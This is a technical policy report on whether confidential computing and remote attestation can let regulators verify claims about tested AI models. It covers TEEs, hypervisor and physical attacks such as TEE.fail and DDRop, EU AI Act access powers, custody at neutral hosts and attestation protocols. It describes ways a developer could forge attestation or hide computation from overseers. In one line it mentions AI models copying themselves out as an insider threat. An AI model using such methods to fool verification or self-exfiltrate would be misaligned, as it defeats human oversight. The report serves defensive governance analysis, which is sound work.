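# Confidential computing for verifying AI systems to regulators: which components are ready and what must be tested

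## What a regulator has to check, and the basic terms

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that protect data and programs while they are in use. Chip makers developed it for cloud customers who wanted to run sensitive software on rented machines without trusting the cloud provider. Researchers in AI governance have since taken it up as a way for a regulator to confirm facts about an AI model that its developer will not hand over. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof, which lets one party show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

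The developer needs to keep the model's weights secret. These are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator who tests the model needs to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who sees them beforehand can train the model to pass, and because questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous to circulate.

### One statement, six claims

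Suppose a developer tells a regulator that model M passed safety test T with result R, and that M is the model the public uses. This statement contains six claims, and any one of them can be false while the other five are true.

1. The right weights: the model under test was M, and not a weaker or more cautious relative.
2. The right test: the questions, scoring code and settings were those of T, with nothing dropped.
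3. An unaltered run: nobody slipped in an extra instruction, a filter or a different program between start and finish.
4. An honest result: R is what the run produced, and not the best of twenty attempts.
5. The same model in service: requests from the public go to M, with the same safeguards around it.
6. Nothing left out: the developer has no other relevant computation, such as a second deployment or a further round of training, that it has failed to declare.

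*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) divides the problem into three broader questions: whether a company's declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the agreed policy, and whether the declarations are complete. The first four claims above concern accuracy and the fifth concerns policy. The sixth concerns completeness, which differs from the other two because evidence about declared computations cannot reveal undeclared ones. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation of how much computation a company could hide. In a data centre with 10,000 AI processors, each doing 10^15 operations a second, one per cent of the processors would together do 10^17 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,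 a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence.

In the glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for makers of the most advanced models, one "model" may have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. A regulator who wants to compare the tested model with the public one therefore has to define M as a single version, including the instructions and filters that surround the weights. All six claims could hold even if T measures nothing useful, and no hardware can determine whether T is a good test.

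### Why ordinary checks leave gaps

Outside evaluators often test a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send the model prompts and receive its answers. The developer controls which model responds, so it could give the evaluator one version and everyone else another, and the answers would not show which version produced them. It can also read the evaluator's prompts as they arrive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators tend to get days of access instead of weeks, along with technical information that they often cannot verify. For example, Apollo Research (a testing organisation) and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue for deeper access, up to "white-box"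 access, where the evaluator can inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it. This would improve the test by helping to uncover abilities that prompting alone misses, but it would not establish which model the public gets.

A contract increases the penalty for a false statement but gives the other side no way to detect one. Under the Code of Practice, for example, developers promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. An evaluator who relies on this promise cannot check whether logging is off.

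Inspectors on a site visit can count machines and read configuration files, but they can't tell by looking at a rack of processors which model weights it holds, and an engineer can replace the software an hour after they leave. Cloud security has the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that audits of Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating customers' workloads, provide no technical guarantee that the designs the auditors examined match the ones in production.

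The regulator could simply take a copy of the weights and run the test itself. It would then be sure of the test, the run and the result. But this would put one of the most valuable files in the industry on another set of machines, and the regulator would still have only the developer's word that the copy matches the model users are getting. Security fears of this kind already hold back much less intrusive arrangements. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven kinds of risk in giving outside evaluators access, with model theft listed first. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators then lack what they need for a proper assessment.

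### The cryptographic and computing terms

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, and a sound function makes it infeasible to construct two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of M, written H(M), without disclosing M, and anyone who later holds a file can check whether it is M. The procedure for applying the function to a model also matters. Gloria Z warns that if the procedure doesn't fix the order of the values, or takes the hash too early while the model is loading, two models that behave quite differently could have the same hash.

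A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature shows where the message came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true.

A nonce is a random number used only once. The regulator sends a nonce with each request and requires the signed reply to include it. A reply recorded before the request cannot contain the nonce, so the developer cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.

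For the first four claims, then, a regulator would want a record of roughly this form:

Sign_k( H(M), H(T), R, n )

The record is a signature, made with key k, over the hash of the model, the hash of the test, the result and the nonce. Its value as evidence depends on who holds k and what the signer observed. If the developer holds the key, the record is little better than the developer's own word. Confidential computing is meant to keep the key inside the processor, out of the developer's reach, and to use it to sign only what the processor itself has recorded.

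Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. In a data centre, it commonly takes place inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with others. The hypervisor is the software that creates and manages these virtual machines. In an ordinary set-up it can read their memory, so whoever controls the hypervisor can see the weights, the prompts and the answers.

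A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE more cautiously, as providing "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside it or change the code. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, confidential computing aims to shrink that base to the processor and the software inside the enclave, leaving out the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the firmware that starts the machine.

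As software loads, the hardware records a hash of it, called a measurement. Remote attestation is a signed report of these measurements that a distant party checks before trusting the machine. Trust in the signing key depends on a root of trust, normally a key belonging to the chip maker.

### Three adversaries

How much such a report is worth depends on who might want to fake it, and three cases need separate treatment.

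The operator is a dishonest employee, or an outside cloud company whose machines the developer rents. Confidential computing was built for this commercial case. A white paper that the security company Irregular wrote with Anthropic describes three parties: the model's owner, the user with sensitive data, and the cloud provider that hosts both and wants to assure them that it cannot see their secrets. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for its confidential AI products, anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data centre and support staff, should be unable to see model weights or decrypted memory through the platform's normal controls.

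The owner is the audited company itself, which runs the test on its own machines. NVIDIA's document also lists what its protection does not cover: a malicious software image from the model provider, logging of user data by the application, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, side channels (leaks through timing or patterns of memory use, for example) and physical attack. An audited developer is in a position to do almost all of these things. In commercial use, the party that writes the software wants the protection to work, but in an audit that party is under suspicion, owns the building and may gain if the protection fails. Gloria Z regards the extraction of keys by someone with physical access as "relatively low-hanging fruit" where a treaty is at stake. Without breaking the protection, the owner can also run the approved model in one attested virtual machine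 and start a second, unreported virtual machine beside it. The first machine's report will still be genuine.

The state here means a government with influence over suppliers. Anyone who holds a chip maker's signing keys, or can get the chip maker to certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements without possessing the chip. A better enclave does not prevent this, because every later check depends on the root of trust. Gloria Z concludes that parties to a treaty probably could not accept relying only on chip makers headquartered in one country. Even without a treaty, a European regulator who checks an American developer's model on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware already depends on a root of trust under the jurisdiction of the developer's own government.

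The adversaries in the Code of Practice are weaker than the last two. Its "non-state external threats" are groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with no prior access to the target. Its "insider threats" include disgruntled staff, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out. The developer is the victim in all of these cases, and they do not include a developer that forges its own evidence.

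### What regulators can demand now

The European Commission has the widest powers of access. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises AI) may evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or when it is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

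The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedural rules. Access may extend to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and to inspecting and modifying the system's state while the model runs. It may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can tell the provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's tests. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

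This right to inspect is very broad, but the rules provide no way to establish that the system being inspected is the one in use, or that the logging is actually off. The regulation addresses authenticity only for documents, which must carry a qualified electronic signature when they are sent to the Commission electronically. The signature identifies the person or company that sent a file, but it doesn't show what ran on a machine.

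Enforcement is new and thinly staffed. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

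An evaluator can have access to a model without it being publicly clear which version it received, as testing by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's Mythos arrived five months after it was announced and more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to share it. Anthropic has also released a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and neither the company nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing. The first of the six claims, which concerns the configuration being tested, therefore remains publicly unresolved. ENISA may well know the answer, but anyone who later reads its findings will need to know it too.

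Under the Code of Practice, signatories also give the AI Office a Model Report before release and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. In most cases, 20 business days is an appropriate period for the evaluators' work. Even with the Code and the Commission's powers, a regulator checking the six claims must take the following on trust.

| Claim | What the EU rules and the Code provide | What rests on the developer's word |
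|---|---|---|
| Right weights | Access to weights on request | That the weights supplied are M |
| Right test | The Commission or its experts can run their own test; otherwise the Model Report describes the developer's | That the developer ran the test it describes |
| Unaltered run | Access to hosting infrastructure; logging off on request | That nothing else intervened, and that logging stayed off |
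| Honest result | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation | That the list is complete and the samples are random |
| Same model in service | A description of each version on the market; a new report before any deliberate change that materially alters the model's capabilities | That users get the version described |
| Nothing left out | Requests for information | That the answer is complete |

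None of these rules requires attestation as evidence for a regulator. The Code mentions the technology once, in an appendix on security, where signatories are to protect unreleased weights in use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". This is meant to prevent theft, and a signatory may choose a different safeguard that achieves the same objective. The appendices on evaluators' access contain nothing comparable. However, the Commission's decision on access must specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions", which looks broad enough to let it ask for an attested machine. That would be a new use of the power, and a provider could contest it.

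Britain and the United States have less regulation to build on. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Code's chairs said in July 2025 that the British institute had no regulation to enforce. The clearest official recognition of TEEs as evidence comes from data protection. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance *Trusted execution environments* that a TEE can help an organisation demonstrate that it took appropriate steps to reduce risk. The guidance advises companies on how to show compliance but does not require anyone to use a TEE.

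### How the readiness ratings work

Vendors, researchers and policy writers describe parts of this technology as "ready", but they often mean different things by the word. This report uses four grades of readiness to distinguish those meanings.

- In production use: organisations run the component routinely for real customers or users.
- Shown in a pilot: parties with something to hide from each other have used it on a real task, at least once.
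- Shown only in research: a prototype or experiment works, usually with a small model or with no opposing party.
- Not yet shown: designs or arguments exist, but no public demonstration.

A readiness grade means little unless it states the scale and the adversary it applies to. Google, Microsoft and Tencent sell confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. That component is therefore in production use at cloud scale, with the cloud operator as the adversary. It does not get the same grade against an owner who keeps the machine on its own premises, because its makers never offered it for that use. Scale can lower a grade just as much. Gloria Z notes that the research protocols for verifying AI workloads with TEEs have worked with a small model inside a processor's enclave but have not yet been tested on frontier models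 in production.

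## Processor enclaves: keeping the machine's operator out

A confidential virtual machine starts as an ordinary disk image that the customer gives to whoever runs the host computer. The host copies the image into memory and hands it to the processor, which hashes it before running it. The image is unencrypted at this stage, as ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out, so the host can read everything in it. A developer who put the weights in the image, or an evaluator who put the test questions there, would reveal them to the host. The image therefore has to start without secrets. Their owner sends them later over an encrypted connection, after checking the processor's report of what it loaded.

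Each virtual machine gets its own key for encrypting memory. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the chip manages these keys, and the number of keys limits how many confidential virtual machines one server can run. AMD lists 15 keys for its first generation of EPYC server chips and 1,006 for the 9004 series. In Intel's version, TDX, the processor reserves a range of keys that it accepts only in a special mode. Trusted firmware called the TDX module controls this mode.

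Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from overwriting a protected machine's memory or moving parts of it around. According to Intel (2026), TDX also marks every 64-byte line of memory to show whether a protected machine owns it. A hypervisor that tries to read an owned line gets a fixed pattern, so it can't collect even the encrypted contents. It can still overwrite the line, but the processor flags the damage when the protected machine next reads it. AMD's processors keep a table of which machine owns each page of memory, and they encrypt register contents whenever a virtual machine stops running. The hypervisor still decides when a protected machine runs and can switch it off.

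Inside the chip the data stays in plain form. The processor encrypts it on its way out to the memory modules, in blocks of 16 bytes, with a standard method called AES-XTS:

C = E(K, a, P)

P is the content of the block, a is its address, K is the key, and C is what reaches the memory module. Nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing the same content to the same address twice produces the same C. An old C also decrypts correctly, so the encryption doesn't reveal whether data is current or stale. The ownership checks prevent software on the host from exploiting this gap, but they do little against someone with physical access to the wiring.

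When the machine shuts down, its key is lost and any data left in the memory modules becomes unreadable. This protects the owner's weights, but it also destroys evidence. The signed test result therefore has to leave the enclave before shutdown. Any log that must survive has to be saved to disk, encrypted with a separate key that is either tied to that machine or released by a third party after a fresh check.

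### SGX, confidential virtual machines and Nitro

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a single program. The programmer splits the application into a trusted part, which runs in the enclave, and an untrusted part, which deals with the operating system and the network. A small trusted part is easier for an auditor to review. According to ANSSI, however, developers found the split awkward and turned to frameworks that load the whole application into the enclave, which removes this advantage. SGX also does not support GPUs.

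A confidential virtual machine runs existing software without changes, but it adds a whole operating system to the trusted computing base, and usually some of the cloud provider's code. The provider often supplies the firmware that starts the virtual machine and the virtual security chip that records its later start-up steps. ANSSI found no cloud offering that let the customer audit that whole chain.

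With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a customer who rents a virtual machine splits off a second, smaller one with no disk and no network connection except a local channel to the first. This keeps out the customer's own administrators and anyone who has broken into the first machine. But the customer still has to trust Amazon, which designs the isolation, operates the machines and signs the reports, whereas SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP aim to keep the operator out.

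No enclave of any kind protects data after it leaves, a limit Gloria Z illustrates with Nitro. In the example, a user runs an AI assistant in a Nitro Enclave and confirms that Amazon is running exactly the intended software. The assistant then sends each prompt to a model hosted elsewhere, outside the enclave's protection.

| | What it protects | Memory limit | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
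| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Up to 1 terabyte on servers | Intel, and whoever wrote the enclave's code and framework |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The server's memory; the number of keys also limits how many machines can run | The chip maker, the guest operating system and, usually, some of the cloud's start-up code |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine carved out of the customer's own | A share of the parent machine's memory | Amazon, as both designer and operator |

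Intel announced the one-terabyte SGX limit in 2020. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill that terabyte and would need GPUs to run at a useful speed anyway. In an audit of a frontier model, the processor enclave would mostly hold the test questions, the scoring program and the keys, and check the GPUs beside it. Confidential virtual machines suit this role best because NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on them.

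All of this technology is in routine commercial use. Microsoft's cloud already had finance, healthcare and government customers using it in 2020, according to the same announcement. VMware now offers SEV-SNP as a "production-ready capability" for companies that run their own data centres. The heaviest use outside the clouds may be in cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted computing helps build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on the same general design.

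These deployments show that the technology works at scale and that customers will pay for it. They are weak evidence that it would stop a holder determined to cheat, because a cloud company could lose a lot of business by attacking its own customers.

### What software on the host can learn or change

A hypervisor that can't read a protected machine's memory can still track which parts of it the machine uses, and when. Programs on the same chip also share components such as caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The time one program takes to fetch something can therefore reveal what another has just used. If a program's behaviour depends on a secret, these side channels can leak part of the secret.

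Researchers have turned such observations into general-purpose tools. TDXRay traces the memory access patterns of Intel's confidential virtual machines, down to single lines of memory, and SNPeek does similar work on AMD's. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD classes the techniques as known, documented and outside the protections SEV-SNP offers, and advises programmers to use "constant-time" algorithms, whose timing doesn't depend on the secrets they handle. Cryptographers write short routines this way, but doing the same for a complete testing program that processes text would be a large job. In its *SNPeek* bulletin, AMD takes the same position and adds that features of its newer Zen 5 processors address some of the leaks.

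These leaks put different secrets at risk depending on who runs the host. If a cloud company runs it, both the model's weights and the evaluator's questions are at risk. If the developer runs it, only the questions are at risk, because the developer already has the weights.

Other flaws have gone beyond leakage and defeated the isolation outright, using nothing but software on the host:

- *Fabricked* let a malicious host read the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that ETH Zurich disclosed it to AMD in August 2025, and that AMD published its guidance in April 2026, with patches for three generations of processors.
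- *Mior* (2026), published in September, again gave a malicious hypervisor the ability to read and change protected memory or to forge reports. It exploited the same internal part of AMD's processors as *Fabricked*.
- *SKYFALL* allows privileged software to recover data from inside AMD confidential virtual machines, partly through gaps in earlier patches. AMD has assigned it an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities.
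- AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* bulletin describes a flaw through which a hypervisor could corrupt the working memory of a protected machine running on the same processor core. AMD has released mitigations.

AMD treats flaws of this kind as defects and fixes them, and an attestation report includes firmware version numbers, so a regulator can refuse machines that lack the latest patch. The delay before a flaw becomes public is harder to deal with. About eight months passed between the private disclosure of *Fabricked* and its publication, and anyone who had found the flaw independently could have forged reports during that time or earlier. A regulator that relies on stored reports would need to recheck old ones whenever such a flaw is published, and might have to repeat some tests.

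### Physical access

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik disclosed the TEE.fail attack, which defeats the current protections of Intel and AMD. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system and a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1,000, with second-hand equipment and hobbyist skills, compared with around $170,000 for such a set-up in earlier work. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, includes an account that says the attack takes three minutes.

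The worst result for an auditor is that the researchers extracted the key an Intel machine uses to sign attestation reports, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for any software on any computer, even one with no protection. This also let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads outside any TEE, and present another computer's attestation as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence against this kind of leak switched on.

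Both companies replied on 28 October 2025 that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, from the fourth-generation Xeon Scalable to the Xeon 6, and repeats the company's earlier position. That position is consistent with what Intel tells customers. Its technical paper rates TDX's protection against physical attack as "partial" for secrecy, absent for the replay of old data and, in the default mode, absent for tampering.

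AMD does not always refuse to patch flaws that fall outside its threat model. It declined to act on an earlier physical attack, described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, but in December 2025 it began patching another out-of-scope flaw that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes those patches as an additional layer of defence. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. The weakness behind TEE.fail is in the encryption hardware, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has told them no update can change it.

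The weakness also results from an industry choice. The original SGX, for personal computers, encrypted data differently on every write and could detect stale data, but it could protect only about 512 megabytes. Intel gave up both properties to protect a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has since discontinued the stronger version, partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix "is not realistic as of 2026".

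A second, cheaper attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 worth of parts for a small device that interferes with memory at full speed. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and, as in TEE.fail, must control the host's software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing.

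After the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended its best available setting, an optional mode that adds an integrity check to each line of memory. In that mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could no longer use DDRop to read or tamper with someone else's virtual machine. They could still use it to give their own virtual machine, running any software they liked, the measurement of an approved one. The mode therefore offers a good deal of protection to a bank worried about its cloud provider but little to a regulator, because the virtual machine the regulator suspects belongs to the party holding the server.

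AMD has announced one hardware change to its server processors since TEE.fail. It lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the new features of its EPYC 9006 processors, which were shipping by late July 2026, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026). That is more than Intel or AMD had offered before, but the phrase doesn't identify which attacks the chips resist. Until outside researchers test them, a regulator has no grounds to treat them as resistant to TEE.fail or DDRop. AMD also announced tamper-resistant devices in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are embedded chips in its Versal line, not server processors.

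### The French agency's position

ANSSI published its position paper on 17 October 2025, eleven days before the two vendors responded to TEE.fail, so its doubts did not depend on that attack. It recommends switching on confidential computing wherever it is available, as an added layer of defence. The technology shrinks the trusted computing base and makes attacks by the host or by other customers harder. But ANSSI judges it "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks.

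The paper bases this judgement on four kinds of attacker. Ordinary virtual machines should be adequate against another customer on the same server, and confidential ones add a margin of protection. Against a malicious administrator, confidential computing is the only hardware protection on the market, but it works only if the customer can verify every layer of software and has hardened the workload against a hostile host. ANSSI regards both conditions as difficult to meet and notes that researchers have regularly defeated the protections over the past ten years. Vendors do not claim to stop physical attackers, or attackers within the chip maker or its supply chain.

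The platforms also lack certification. Common Criteria, the international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products, had no profile for this kind of remote protected execution when ANSSI wrote. None of the Intel, AMD or Arm platforms had gone through such an evaluation. ANSSI also finds that confidential computing can't by itself meet the relevant section of SecNumCloud, the French standard for trusted cloud services. A regulator therefore can't rely on someone else's certificate, as it usually would.

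ANSSI advises customers who distrust their cloud provider to switch to a trusted one or use dedicated hardware in a physically controlled place. In an audit, the regulator is in the position of the customer and the developer is in that of the provider. By analogy, ANSSI's advice suggests that the test should run on machines that the regulator, or someone it trusts, physically controls, and that the regulator should not rely on an enclave in the developer's own building.

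### Can custody make up for it?

An audited company that holds its own servers has unlimited unsupervised access to them. If it extracted one key, it could report that an approved model had taken an approved test when neither had run on the machine, and every signature would be valid. Extracting the key would cost a trivial amount compared with the fines available under the AI Act. Enclaves still have value as a deterrent, because a company that might otherwise need only one misleading sentence in a report would have to commission a deliberate hardware forgery. That would require several skilled employees, who might talk, and would be hard to explain as a mistake. But this deterrent depends on people's conduct, and the regulator could not verify from the reports that it had worked.

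One response is to move the servers from the developer to a neutral host. The attacks give this some support, since TEE.fail and DDRop both require someone to open the machine. If the host keeps the servers in a locked cage, with cameras, seals and occasional inspections, the developer loses both physical access and control of the host's software. This is closer to the commercial case for which vendors designed enclaves. The enclave is still useful because it keeps the weights and the questions from the host. The developer would then need the host's help to forge a result.

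Locks and seals have to protect the machine for its whole life, not just during the test, because someone who has extracted a key can remove the equipment and leave an ordinary-looking server that will pass any later inspection. An inspector is more likely to catch DDRop, since its device has to stay in place while the attacker uses it. To prevent earlier tampering, the servers need to go straight from the factory to the neutral host without passing through the developer's hands. Even then, De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit as a way in, along with data-centre insiders and government-compelled access. Repairs also create a risk, because replacing a failed memory module means breaking the seal at the place where these attacks occur.

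The regulator must also know that the report came from one of the caged machines, which standard attestation does not establish. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying a report to the connection that delivers it. None of them prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine while the client checked a genuine one. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and withholding secrets from all others. Intel says that platform owners can already use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem of showing which data centre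 a confidential virtual machine runs in. Several blockchain projects are implementing location checks and approved lists. In an audit, someone other than the developer would have to keep the list.

A neutral host may also be hard to find. The obvious candidates are the large cloud companies, but Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Their interests do differ from the developers', and a cloud company that helped forge an audit would risk a much larger business. Even so, a regulator might prefer a public computing centre or its own machine room.

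Custody is limited most by scale. A safety test might need a handful of servers for a few weeks, and data centres routinely cage, seal and watch that many. The public service runs on thousands of machines, many in buildings that the developer controls, with engineers going in and out every day. Custody can therefore support the four claims about the test itself, but it supports the claim that the public gets the same model much less well, and it does not reveal computation that the developer has kept off the list.

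### Readiness against each adversary

The ratings below are for processor enclaves without GPUs. The rating for an owner on its own premises is the most likely to change, if independent researchers test the EPYC 9006 and find that its new protections hold.

| Adversary | Readiness | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, using software only | In production use | Cloud scale, on fully patched machines; ANSSI advises against relying on it to stop targeted, active attacks |
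| Operator, with brief physical access | Not yet shown | The vendors exclude this case, so protection comes from the data centre's locks and staff checks |
| Owner, on its own premises | Not yet shown | Any scale; researchers have forged reports on fully updated Intel machines for under $1,000 |
| Owner, with the servers at a neutral host | Shown only in research | A few servers for a test; blockchain projects are adopting lists of approved machines, but against different opponents |
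| State with influence over a chip maker | Not yet shown | Any scale; the vendors' designs assume an honest manufacturer |

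## Remote attestation: proving what is running

An enclave prevents the host from accessing a program, but a remote regulator also has to know which program the enclave contains. Remote attestation supplies this information in a signed report. Its usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles involved when one computer has to show another that it is in a trustworthy state. In an audit of an AI model, the following parties would fill these roles.

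| Role | What it does | Who would fill it in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own hardware and software | The server running the test, which may belong to the developer, a cloud company or a neutral host |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | Whoever builds the software: often the developer for the model server, and the evaluator for the test program |
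| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and endorsements | The regulator, or a service run by the chip maker or the cloud company |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The regulator, the developer before it releases the weights, and the evaluator before it releases the questions |

The architecture allows one organisation to hold any combination of roles. A developer could run the test on its own server, supply the expected measurements and operate the verifier. The regulator would then receive a correctly formatted result, but the developer would have checked itself.

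Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a machine, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A verifier might find that a server runs the approved software on a processor that lacks the latest security patch. The regulator would still have to decide whether to accept a test performed on that server.

The evidence can reach the regulator by two routes. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its raw evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to a verifier. In the "passport" model, the server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. The background-check model suits an audit better, because the regulator keeps the raw evidence and can have a different verifier check it later.

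### How the hardware records what it loads

A server starts in layers. In the example Birkholz and colleagues give, permanent code in the chip starts a small loading program, which starts the core of the operating system (the kernel). Each layer hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register, a small storage location that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

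Only a restart clears the register. A malicious loading program could record a false hash for the kernel, but the chip has already recorded the loading program's hash. No earlier layer measures the permanent code, so the chip maker has to vouch for it.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how changing one component affects the register values that follow. The register starts at zero. Each step multiplies the old value by seven, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. In the altered case, someone has changed one line of the kernel, so the kernel has an unrelated hash.

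| Component | Approved hash | Register | Hash with altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Kernel | 580 | 078 | 902 | 400 |
| Test program | 333 | **879** | 333 | **133** |

The test program is identical in both cases, but the final values differ, so a verifier expecting 879 rejects the machine. Loading the approved test program before the approved kernel would also change the register's final value, to 397.

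With this toy arithmetic, an attacker who altered the kernel could easily restore the value 879 by using a test program whose hash was 079. Real registers use hash functions with outputs of 256 bits or more, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a program for them.

Intel's TDX has registers of this kind. AMD's SEV-SNP produces a single "launch digest" when a virtual machine starts, but software can extend the chain by nesting one hash inside another. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes this approach in the enclaves that run AI features on users' private messages. Their launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel and a small start-up file system. That file system contains the hash of the main file system, which includes a program that checks each application before loading it.

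### From the nonce to the release of secrets

With the measurements recorded, the exchange between the regulator and the server has five steps.

1. The regulator sends the server a nonce.
2. Software inside the enclave creates a new pair of keys for this session and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The enclave gives the processor the nonce and a hash of the session's public key. The processor signs both, together with the measurements and its own firmware versions: Report = Sign_chip( measurements, firmware versions, H(public key), n ).
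4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, the nonce, the patch level and the measurements.
5. If every check succeeds, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, encrypted so that only the holder of the session's private key can read them.

The developer and the evaluator should each send their own nonce, because a nonce proves freshness only to the party that chose it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a variant in which the encrypted model is already on the machine and the model's owner releases only the decryption key, so the developer need not send a terabyte of weights at the last step.

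WhatsApp's system follows much the same sequence every time a phone connects. The phone checks three linked certificates. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key unique to one processor, and that key signs the report. Meta builds the root key and the minimum acceptable patch levels into the app.

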